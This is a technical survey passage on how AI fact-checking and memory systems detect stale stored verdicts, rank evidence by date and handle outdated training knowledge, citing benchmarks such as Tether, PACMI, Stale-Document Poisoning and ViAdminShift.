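| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain notes, the error rate rose from 55% one step from the fault to 71% at three or more steps. When the retrieved notes contained nothing about the failure and the agent decided from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 failing items. A smarter model would not have helped, because those notes look the same whether or not the key is still good. A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe only because the agent rechecked nearly everything.

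Tether depends on complete links. In a variant test, some relations came up in a separate conversation from the verdict. The share of failing items published rose to 9.4% when the relation came up before the verdict and to 22.1% when it came up after. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, kept the notes, the agent published 30% of failing items in the main test.

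The histories are also synthetic and state every dependency explicitly, but Wang and colleagues did replay 24 real security advisories for Go libraries. When the user forwarded the advisory and asked for a recheck, Tether published none of the items that failed because of something upstream, compared with 62% with plain notes. When the user only mentioned a range of affected versions in passing, the model failed to mark most of those versions, and the agent published two thirds of the directly affected items.

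A fact-checking system would need to change Tether in at least three ways. Tether withdraws only passing verdicts, but a "refuted" goes stale just as easily, as the 4.0% claim shows. Tether also rechecks a verdict at every request once a newer version of any of its sources is on record. If a verdict on October's unemployment rate listed "the jobs release" as its source, the December 4 release would trigger a needless recheck each time anybody asked about October. The verdict should link to October's figure instead of the publication. Finally, Tether withdraws a verdict when any of its supports fails. Doyle's rule is better for a claim that two independent sources each confirm, because the verdict still holds if one of them fails.

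### PACMI: four states instead of two

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. In its example, a trip-planning agent learns that a hotel has sold out for January 10. A language model compares this news with the stored memories and decides which ones the news directly replaces. The old availability note becomes superseded. A program then follows the dependency links, marking a claim that the note supported as "needs verification" and a decision that used the claim as "historical only". If several paths reach the same memory, it takes the state furthest from active. The system never deletes the text, so it can still answer questions about the past.

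When a question comes in, PACMI ranks memories partly by state and makes one more model call to check whether the question contains an outdated assumption.

The test had 100 cases. Each had six old memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed the old fact, and one about the past. PACMI got 99% right, and the best competing method, modelled on A-Mem, got 90%. The gap came entirely from questions that assumed the old fact. A method that had a language model overwrite old memories scored only 42% on questions about the past, which is a good reason to keep every version.

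The experiment is much weaker evidence that following links helps. Removing that step raised errors from 3 to 11 in 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories and the model saw about five entries, so it almost always saw the new evidence anyway. Human annotators supplied the links, so the experiment also didn't test that step, which is where Tether went wrong. PACMI needed 400 extra model calls over the whole test, while the next highest method needed 100.

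### Noticing the change in the first place

Following links is useful only once the system knows that something at the start of the chain has changed. The simplest change is a new value for the same thing. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a fixed rule for this case, used in MemStrata, a product made by Yadav's own company. The program reduces each statement to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080", and looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation. If the object differs, it closes the old entry and opens a new one. If the object is the same, it treats the statement as a repeat. This decision uses no similarity score or language model.

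Yadav had a good reason to avoid similarity scores. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, statements that contradicted the original had an average similarity to it of 0.812, slightly higher than the 0.800 for statements that restated it, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

On four small sets of 20 to 30 changed facts each, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly. Ordinary similarity search answered 20% to 47% correctly, partly because the model often declined to answer. When Yadav forced an answer, ordinary search gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, and MemStrata did so at most 3% of the time. The two performed similarly on facts that hadn't changed.

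These sets suit the rule very well because the old and new statements are identical except for the value. The program applied the rule to about 97% of such changes, but to about 44% in a messier natural-language set, which Yadav left out of the results. The test also used the order in which statements arrived as their order in time. Fact-checkers often read old articles after new ones, so under this rule a 2024 article read this afternoon would retire this morning's figure. The comparison has to use valid time instead. The subject or relation also has to include the period, or November's 4.0% would retire October's 4.1%.

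A revoked key doesn't contradict "grouse passed verification", so no rule of this kind will catch it, and much other news of change is just as indirect. *STALE* tests 400 such scenarios. In some, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others it concerns a different fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed each pair of remarks within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation (a token is a word or part of one) and asked three questions about it. The table shows two of the models they tested, both of which now have successors.

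| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, different fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, different fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Asks for help that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

The drop in the middle row is the most worrying result for a fact-checker, because people often paste in claims that presuppose something, such as "the minister who can still block the bill".

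The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions in the first two rows. But when storing the new remark, it marked only 3.3% of the related old entries it had found as needing an update, so it kept both the old and new versions. When a new remark arrives, the study's own prototype, CUPMem, decides whether old entries need an update and also checks parts of the store that the change might affect. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

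Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, but a person might reasonably ask the user before concluding that.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to limit such guesses. One model liberally flags old notes that newer ones may have made out of date, and a second step checks each pair against the original text and its dates. For example, a confirmed change of destination can cancel an existing itinerary, but a later chat about trains doesn't. Even when an old note is confirmed to be out of date, the newer one still needs its own check. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so they will miss some changes.

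### What happens when old notes stay in view

If a system skips invalidation and relies on the model to pick the newest of several notes, the model may use an outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with 74 questions whose answers had changed. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and told the model that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, both models tested got every question right. When the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error was the outdated answer. The setup probably exaggerates the effect, because the "new" facts were invented and the old ones often matched common knowledge. For example, the models had to accept Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*.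 Both models are also small. Still, keeping withdrawn verdicts out of the prompt is an easy precaution.

Agents that can look up the sources behind their notes often look up the wrong ones. In an experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent inherits six one-line notes about a struggling business and can check the sources of two. One note warns against repeating a targeted discount. A later record has withdrawn the warning, but the agent learns this only if it checks that note's source.

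In the main run, agents built on six Claude and GPT models had two lookups each and followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 trials. When Nakayashiki used one of those lookups to check the warning for them, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern. Agents given four lookups checked the warning 89% of the time.

Adding the date of the latest source record to every note made no clear difference. In a store with three warnings, adding one sentence telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options raised the number of matching decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The outdated warning in this experiment concerned the option that looked most attractive, so the sentence may help less elsewhere. A fact-checking agent that can make only a few checks could follow a similar rule and recheck the stored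 verdicts that would decide its answer.

### Notes that lose their dates

An AI system needs dates and sources to tell when to withdraw a stored verdict, but it can lose both when it writes the note. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) presents a program that compares each new note with its source text. The program's seven checks include one for dropped dates, one for lost hedges ("may have") and one for lost attributions ("according to"). None of the outside collections Kwon tested the program on marks dates, so nobody has shown how well the date check works.

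The model can also invent dates. Kwon ran a version of Mem0 on ten sentences of hearsay and got eight notes, five of which the program flagged. "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a note that Alice became an administrator around late July or early August 2026, though the source contains no date. A bitemporal store would record that invented date as valid time and use it to answer questions without indicating any doubt. Ordinary software should therefore copy the dates of sources and checks from the page or the system clock, and the model should supply only dates that appear in the text.

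How often this happens depends on the material. Kwon found that a lost hedge, attribution, negation or scope explained 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations full of hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business emails, where most bad notes contained plain errors. Kwon did the labelling alone and, when relabelling 40 notes blind, gave only 28 the same label as before.

### What lawyers have done since 1873

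Lawyers have long had a system of this kind. A court decision is a sort of verdict that later cases reuse, and a later court can overrule it without anybody editing the original. In 1873 Frank Shepard began selling gummed slips that listed later citations to a case, for lawyers to paste beside the case in their law books. American lawyers still call checking a case's later citations "Shepardizing". Shepard's is now an online service owned by LexisNexis, and its main rival is Westlaw's KeyCite. Both services, known as citators, use editors and software to record whether each new decision follows, questions or overrules the cases it cites. A coloured symbol beside a case warns readers if later decisions have questioned or overruled it.

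A lawyer who sees a symbol still has to read further, because a court may overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact. Citators also face the problem in the grouse example, since a court overrules one case by name but hundreds of others may have relied on it. KeyCite has a separate warning for a case that relies on an overruled decision, even if no court has criticised that case directly.

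The overruling of *Chevron* shows why such a warning should trigger a review rather than a reversal. The 1984 decision told judges to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. When the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, the Court said that earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions still stood. A program that marked every dependent ruling as bad law would have been wrong about many of them.

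### Is tracking worth the cost?

Tracking takes few resources once the links exist. In Tether, the links took up 11% of the store, writing them raised the note-taking model's token use by 21%, and following them took 0.07 milliseconds per request. Watching the sources takes more. That work grows with the number of sources, not the number of verdicts, so it is worthwhile when many verdicts share a source. For example, one check of the monthly jobs release can update every stored claim about unemployment.

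For a verdict about the current rate, the system should also monitor "the latest official rate" rather than the page the judge cited, because each month's rate appears on a new page.

When a program's source file changes, a build system rebuilds whatever depends on it, and the same files give the same result every time. *MemShift* (2026) attributes the success of invalidation in such systems to this consistency. An AI judge's rechecks are less consistent, so the system can lose a good verdict by withdrawing it needlessly.

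Links also go missing. If each link has a 10% chance of being absent, a chain of three has a 27% chance of being broken (1 − 0.9³). A system therefore still needs expiry times, but they can be longer. In the earlier example of a claim that changes once a year and draws 100 readers a day, the cheapest expiry time was 1.9 days, and checks and stale answers cost about 5.2 cents a day in total. If invalidation catches nine changes out of ten, only the missed tenth can leave a stale verdict in use. The best expiry time then grows by a factor of √10, to about six days, and the cost falls to about 1.7 cents a day. Tracking is worthwhile for that claim if it costs less than the 3.5 cents a day it saves. For a claim with one reader a day, the saving is only about a third of a cent, and plain expiry is probably good enough unless the verdict shares its sources with many others or a stale answer could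 do serious harm.

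## Rechecking a claim when old and new documents disagree

When a stored verdict expires or the system withdraws it, the judge has to check the claim again. The search often returns documents from several dates that contradict each other. On December 5, 2026, a search for "US unemployment rate" could return the December 4 release (4.0%), a fact-check from November (4.1%) and Newsroom America's article of October 9 (4.2%). Each is accurate about its own month. A careful recheck takes four steps:

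1. Put the reference time in the query. For "US unemployment is 4.0%", the system searches for the November 2026 rate.
2. Read two dates from each document: when it came out and what period its figures cover.
3. Decide which documents apply to the reference time, and set the others aside.
4. Judge the claim from the documents that remain.

Most of the errors described below come from skipping the third step and letting the language model sort out the dates while it judges.

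The third step settles only disagreements that come from the passage of time. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates these from disputes of opinion or research, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, and from conflicts in which one source is false. An answer should follow the newer source when the facts have changed, but report both sides of an unresolved dispute.

### The newer document may not turn up

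A document that overrides an older one often uses different words, so a search based on the claim can miss it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original notice of the flaw matches the question almost word for word and lists no fix. The release note with the fix, published two months later, ranked 420th among 2,300 documents because it mentions a "release" and a version number instead of a vulnerability.

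Bacellar compared ordinary similarity search with a two-stage method that first finds documents resembling the question, then looks up everything about the same package, case or drug and applies fixed rules, such as that a recall overrides an approval. A search succeeded if it led to the right answer and, for every overridden document in the top five, the results also included one that overrides it.

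| Collection | Similarity search | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings that overrule earlier ones | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6.4% | 77.4% |

On questions where a patch existed, GPT-4o mini answered that there was none 39% of the time with similarity search and 16% of the time with two stages.

The method suits these collections because their records have formal identifiers and a clear order of authority, which a news story about a minister's resignation lacks. A fact-checker can still use the idea by searching again for the name of the law, drug or dataset with words like "repealed", "recalled" or "revised".

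### One outdated document can overturn a correct answer

If the search finds only the old document, the judge may abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 317 reversals collected from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, medical guidance used to recommend beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and later withdrew or narrowed that advice.

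Each item has a question, the answer that used to be right, the answer that is right now, and a one-line document supporting each answer. The researchers first asked a model the question with no document and kept only the items it answered correctly. Then they asked again with the outdated document. They call the new reply poisoned if it doesn't give the current answer, so an unclear reply also counts.

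They varied the prompt's wording on the medical items. The neutral version introduced the document only as retrieved documentation from a given year.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 30% |
| Calls the document "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Tells the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge | 75% | 66% |
| Both | 76% | 66% |

The instruction to follow the document made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. The 66% and 75% are therefore partly a result of the models following the prompt, and the neutral figures better measure the danger from the document itself. Designers still have a reason to write such instructions, because some models answer from their training instead of the evidence.

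Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, the outdated document overturned 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct medical answers and 85% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Across four models and four subjects, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% and was lowest in software. The document also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. GPT-5.5 now has successors, which may be less affected.

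The same models followed whatever document they got. When six of them received the up-to-date medical document instead, they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier errors and changed no correct answer to a wrong one.

The experiment is harder than a typical recheck in one way, because the model saw only one document and nothing that contradicted it. A language model did the grading, though it agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers.

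Ahmed and colleagues also asked two models, in a separate prompt, whether each medical document was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B called 86 of the 87 up-to-date documents current and 76 of the 87 outdated ones uncertain. But when it answered questions using 49 of the documents it had called uncertain, it failed on 36. The question prompt didn't include its earlier labels. A system that runs this check should therefore remove doubtful documents before the judge sees them. The check also has to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B called every outdated document superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 current ones.

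### The same document judged at two dates

In the experiments above, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might be reacting to their content rather than their age. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources give the date when the old rule stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. For example, a summary of the *Chevron* ruling supports one answer in 2023 but is out of date in 2025.

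A model that understands that documents can expire gives the old answer for the first date, when the document was valid, and the new answer for the second, after it had expired. The score is the share of old answers at the first date minus the share at the second, so 100 is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference. One version of the prompt included only the dates. The others also gave the document's expiry date in a sentence or a small table.

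| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When a sentence stated the end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 items and Llama-3.1-70B on 47. When given only dates, they switched correctly on 6 and 7, respectively.

The researchers then looked inside the two large models, using up to 20 items on which each had correctly switched its answer. They ran the prompt in which the document had expired, but replaced the model's internal values at the answering date with those from the prompt in which the document was still valid. This pushed the model back toward the old answer about as strongly as changing the date itself. The same replacement at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved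 also help the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models probably have no special mechanism for expired evidence.

The weak scores with dates alone don't count heavily against the model, because a document date of 2015 and a question date of 2025 don't show that the rule changed in 2022. The model can get that information only from its training or another document. Once the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates, which ordinary software can do without error. The experiment supplied the end date, but finding it is the hard part of a real recheck.

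### What to record about each document

A publication date on its own is a poor label for evidence. The October 9 article needs something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | October 9, 2026 |
| Period covered | September 2026 |
| Latest official rate from | October 2, 2026 |
| Latest official rate until | November 6, 2026 |
| Replaced by | October's rate, 4.1% |

The end date applies only when the article is used as a source for the current rate. Its 4.2% stopped being current on November 6, but it is still the rate for September. *NuggetIndex* (2026) argues that a system should record when each fact is valid, since a document from 2018 may state something that stays true until 2022.

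Many documents give no such dates, and a model asked to fill in the field may guess. *post-graph-rag* describes a system that records a start or end date only if the text states one and discards vague expressions such as "later", on the grounds that a wrong date is worse than none. This is a good rule, but the system then treats undated facts as valid at all times, which would be dangerous in a fact-checker. An undated claim such as "the minister can block the bill" should be treated as unknown until a dated source confirms it.

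The labels are for the program that picks the evidence. If the question is about the present, expired evidence is best kept out of the judge's prompt, as withdrawn verdicts are. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, asked a small model 130 questions about current values. The model got 95.4% right when the prompt held only the current value and 84.6% when the prompt also gave the old one, as "was A; is now B".

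### Ranking and filtering by date

Researchers tried ranking evidence by date well before large language models became the usual tool for judging claims. Allein and colleagues, whose 2020 paper contrasted the smoking and face-mask claims, tested four ranking rules on 34,924 claims from 26 fact-checking sites. Two rules put the newest evidence first, and one of these left out anything published after the claim. The third favoured evidence published around the same time as the claim, and the fourth favoured evidence published around the same time as the rest of the evidence.

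No rule worked everywhere. Putting the newest documents first raised accuracy (measured as micro-F1) by 2.7 and 3.1 points in two of Allein and colleagues' models and lowered it by 1.3 in the third. When they used the best rule for each site, the gains were 7.4, 8.5 and 3.6 points. They write that they chose the rules on separate development data. But for one model, the chosen rule was also the best, or tied for best, on the test claims at 24 or more of the 26 sites. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the rules were chosen on separate data, so the larger gains are probably too optimistic.

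A follow-up, *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking* (Allein, Saelens and colleagues, 2023), gave the model both publication dates and dates mentioned in the text, and let it learn how to use them. Performance improved by up to 9 points. The researchers could find a publication date for only two thirds of the evidence documents, and missing dates limit every method in this group.

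Ahmed and colleagues tested a simpler remedy that needs no training. Their re-ranker takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each as

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × newness + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing something,

where newness runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table gives the share of poisoned answers before and after re-ranking.

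| Subject and model | Accurate dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With accurate dates, the re-ranker cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. The formula is probably part of the reason. In a collection spanning 40 years, a document gains less than 0.04 over one that is three years older, and a small difference in wording can outweigh that. When the researchers gave the documents wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current one.

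In an easier test with accurate dates, a simple rule that preferred newer documents cut poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. This suggests that a better design would group documents that address the same fact and compare dates only within each group.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, rank by validity instead of newness. If a clause in a document applies from date *s* to date *e*, and the question is about date *t*, the distance between them is

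0 if *t* lies between *s* and *e*, and otherwise the smaller of |*t* − *s*| and |*t* − *e*|.

The system adds further terms for the dates when the question and the document arrived, converts the total into a score and combines that score with similarity. It gives the dates more weight when the question mentions a date. On 12,000 synthetic Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%.

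The approach is sound, but scoring by distance in time is too lenient for a fact-check. October's 4.1% was the latest rate until December 4. On December 5 it is one day out of date, so it scores almost as well as the correct figure, even though this is when a stale verdict does harm. A judge should reject a document whose interval has ended, however recently.

Another remedy is to ignore everything older than a chosen year. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval*, tried this on 327 yes-or-no health questions, with evidence from 20.6 million research abstracts. For each answer, "yes" or "no", precision is how often the system was correct when it gave that answer, and recall is the share of questions with that correct answer that the system got right. Both are averaged over the two answers.

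| Earliest year allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 68.1 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| 2015 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 53.9 |
| 2020 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 58.7 |

The stricter cutoffs raised F1, which combines precision and recall, mainly by improving recall. The 54.7 in the first row is barely above the 50 that a system would get by giving the same answer to every question. Precision peaked with the 2005 cutoff and then fell by 8.4 points.

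Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025), in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking*, cite these figures to support filtering out old studies during the search and then giving recent ones more weight in the verdict. The support is weak because the filter removed old papers from a list the system had already retrieved, so a stricter cutoff also left fewer papers, which helped by itself. Using only the best match, whatever its age, gave an F1 of 62.9, higher than any cutoff achieved.

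### When the newest document is the wrong one

Any rule that favours new documents can fail when an old statement reappears. A news site may republish its October article in December, or an agent may reopen an old file. Yadav tested this with 130 values that had changed in software projects. A memory system that replaced old values with new ones answered 98.5% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10.8% after it read the old statements again, because it treated each one as a new change. Search that put the newest statement first got 6.9%.

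Yadav then added a rule that a value, once replaced, can't become current again just because it reappears. Accuracy recovered to 97.7%, but this was measured on the same cases that had prompted the rule. The rule would also be wrong for unemployment, which really did return to 4.1% in October. Yadav proves that no program can tell a repeated statement from a real return to the old value if it sees only the values and their order, because both produce the same sequence. The program needs evidence of the change itself, such as a new monthly release or a court order. A figure that an article only mentions should not replace one from a release.

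Language models can also favour new documents when no rule tells them to. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then added invented publication dates and had them rank the passages again. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each one above it was a year older. The average move was between about two and five places, though one passage moved 95. In a second test, they gave four models pairs of equally relevant passages, dating the one the model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025. The models reversed their choice in 9% to 25% of cases. All the models are old now, but the weakness is easy to exploit, since a publisher can fix a typo and reset the "last updated" date. A system can avoid the problem by hiding dates from the ranking model and applying the date test in ordinary code.

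That test still depends on the dates being right. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, searching only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important later information. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

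Some pages had gained material since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches through 2023. Others were old articles shown beside current headlines. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Sometimes a missing event was the clue, as when a timeline of the conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war. A language model scored the pages, and its scores exactly matched human scores about three quarters of the time.

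The order of search results can also leak later information. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. A judge deciding whether a senator's claim was true on December 2 should therefore search archived copies of pages from that day rather than rely on a date filter in a live search.

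Scientific papers have reliable publication dates, but the findings they report may be older. Deng and colleagues note that evidence in an introduction typically comes from earlier work. A 2026 paper that merely repeats a 1998 result shows that someone cited the result, but adds no new evidence for it.

A newer source can also be the weaker one. In one example from Vladika and Matthes, the newer source was better. A 1998 article presented ginkgo as a treatment for tinnitus, but a 2018 review of trials concluded that it probably doesn't help. In another example, about whether stress can promote dementia, a 2020 study with 121 citations led their system to the right answer, and a 2021 paper with three citations led it to the wrong one. Keeping only papers with at least 100 citations gave an F1 of 59.1, slightly better than the 2020 cutoff. Citations take years to build up, so a strict minimum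 would exclude the newest trials. For medical claims, it makes more sense to compare study type before date, so that a small new study doesn't displace a large review.

Finally, a claim about the past may have to be checked against an old document. Nam and colleagues include several test questions for which the newest version of the policy gives the wrong answer. A student who enrolled in 2020 may still be under graduation rules that the university has since replaced. The answer to a question about pass/fail grading in the autumn of 2020 depends on the temporary pandemic rule, and a question about tuition in 2015 has to be answered with that year's fee.

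One of the 2020 rules leaves out everything published after the claim. That isn't a general solution either, because it also excludes later revisions, such as the one that turned June 2025's job gain into a loss.

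## When the judge's own knowledge is out of date

A judge can return a stale verdict even when it hasn't been given an outdated document, because it also learned judgments in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until the model predicts its training text well. If thousands of pages name someone as a company's chief executive, the model becomes likely to give that name whenever the subject comes up. These learned verdicts aren't stored as separate entries, so engineers can't attach a date, source or expiry time to them. Retraining on newer text after the facts change helps, but it doesn't reliably remove the old verdict, because years of older text still support it.

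### Models that know the new answer and give the old one

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all its districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the reform to test whether models that have learned of a change apply it. They took wards (small local units) whose province had disappeared in a merger and asked models which province each ward is in. They asked the question plainly, then with a recent month and year in front, then with a mention of the reform. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

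At least 20 of the 67 models knew about the reform. When the question included no date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. When just a date was added, six of the 20 got every ward right. These models had learned both the old and new maps, but they answered from the old one unless the question referred to the present.

Some of the old answers are defensible, since a question that mentions an abolished district could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by leaving out the district and asking about new ward names that had also existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so their old answers had probably followed the wording of the question. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

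This means a model's memory can't be trusted for everything that happened before its knowledge cutoff. The stated cutoff is also only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date, and describes a model that denied knowing of any event after its own stated cutoff. Asking a model what it knows is therefore a poor way to find its cutoff.

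### When "I have no record of this" becomes "this is false"

Early on Saturday, January 3, 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, Fortune (2026) reported that day. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about the news. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity said such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, quotes both replies. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

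The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its data could not cover the raid. Without a search, the right verdict was "not enough evidence". Perplexity's reply dated its information to late 2025 but still dismissed the question's premise.

The mistake is a misuse of a sensible inference. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true once a judge notices that it has no record of the event:

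new odds = old odds × P(no record, if true) / P(no record, if false).

If the US had captured a foreign president in 2019, a large model's training data would almost certainly mention it, so finding no record is strong evidence that it didn't happen. For a raid after the training cutoff, the data would contain no record whether or not the raid happened, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. A judge can still consider a dramatic claim unlikely because its prior odds were low, but it has no grounds for saying "That didn't happen".

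Some models treat a recent date as suspicious. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five chatbots about news from November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, declined to answer 79 questions after it had apparently searched the web, and in 31 of those cases it cited a "future" or "fictional" date. The test software may have lost the search results, which would leave the model with only its training data, which predates the news.

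*RealFactBench* (2025) found a sharp drop in fact-checking performance on claims from after the models' cutoffs. The newer claims may also have been harder, so the cutoff may not explain the whole drop.

### Why a chatbot with web search may not use it

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center disagreed. On January 5, it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Two days is too short to retrain a large model, so the Tow Center concluded that the product is inconsistent about when it searches.

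To save time and money, companies use automated routers to decide which questions need a search. They don't disclose how these routers work. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. That explanation is worrying for fact-checkers because real breaking news often sounds like a hoax.

The Tow Center's evidence is a single question, repeated when far more coverage was online. But its diagnosis fits the studies of search behaviour described below, and its complaint is fair, because a company that advertises live search can't expect users to guess when the search didn't run.

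### Laws that changed after training

ChatGPT's denial was easy to spot because every newspaper contradicted it, but an answer based on a superseded law looks normal. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested whether models make this mistake, using questions about German statutes. A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts kept 312. Of these, 115 depended on an amendment that took effect after November 1, 2024, the cutoff the researchers set for the two models that answered them.

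In one question, a tenant emails a landlord in February 2025 to object to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature, but since January 1, 2025, an email is enough. A model that has learned only the old rule will tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

The table shows the share of answers that got full marks for the outcome and for the legal reasoning.

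| Set-up | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Dated statutes, found by similarity | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |
| Dated statutes, chosen from a table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |

Many of the questions have only two outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of them right. ChatGPT-5.1's 40% without tools is no better than that, and a model that consistently applied the old rule would do worse than guessing. The 0% for reasoning means that no answer earned full marks, but the model's average reasoning score was about 0.2 out of 1. Both models have successors trained on more recent data, which will cover these amendments but not future ones.

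The remedy that worked best resembles the evidence filter described in the last section:

1. A program reads the date of the events from the question.
2. It keeps only the versions of each paragraph that were in force on that date.
3. The model names the statute that applies.
4. The system finds the relevant paragraphs, either by similarity search or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents.
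5. The model answers with the full text of those paragraphs in its prompt.

The two ways of finding paragraphs did about equally well. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, so much of the accuracy probably came from the filter.

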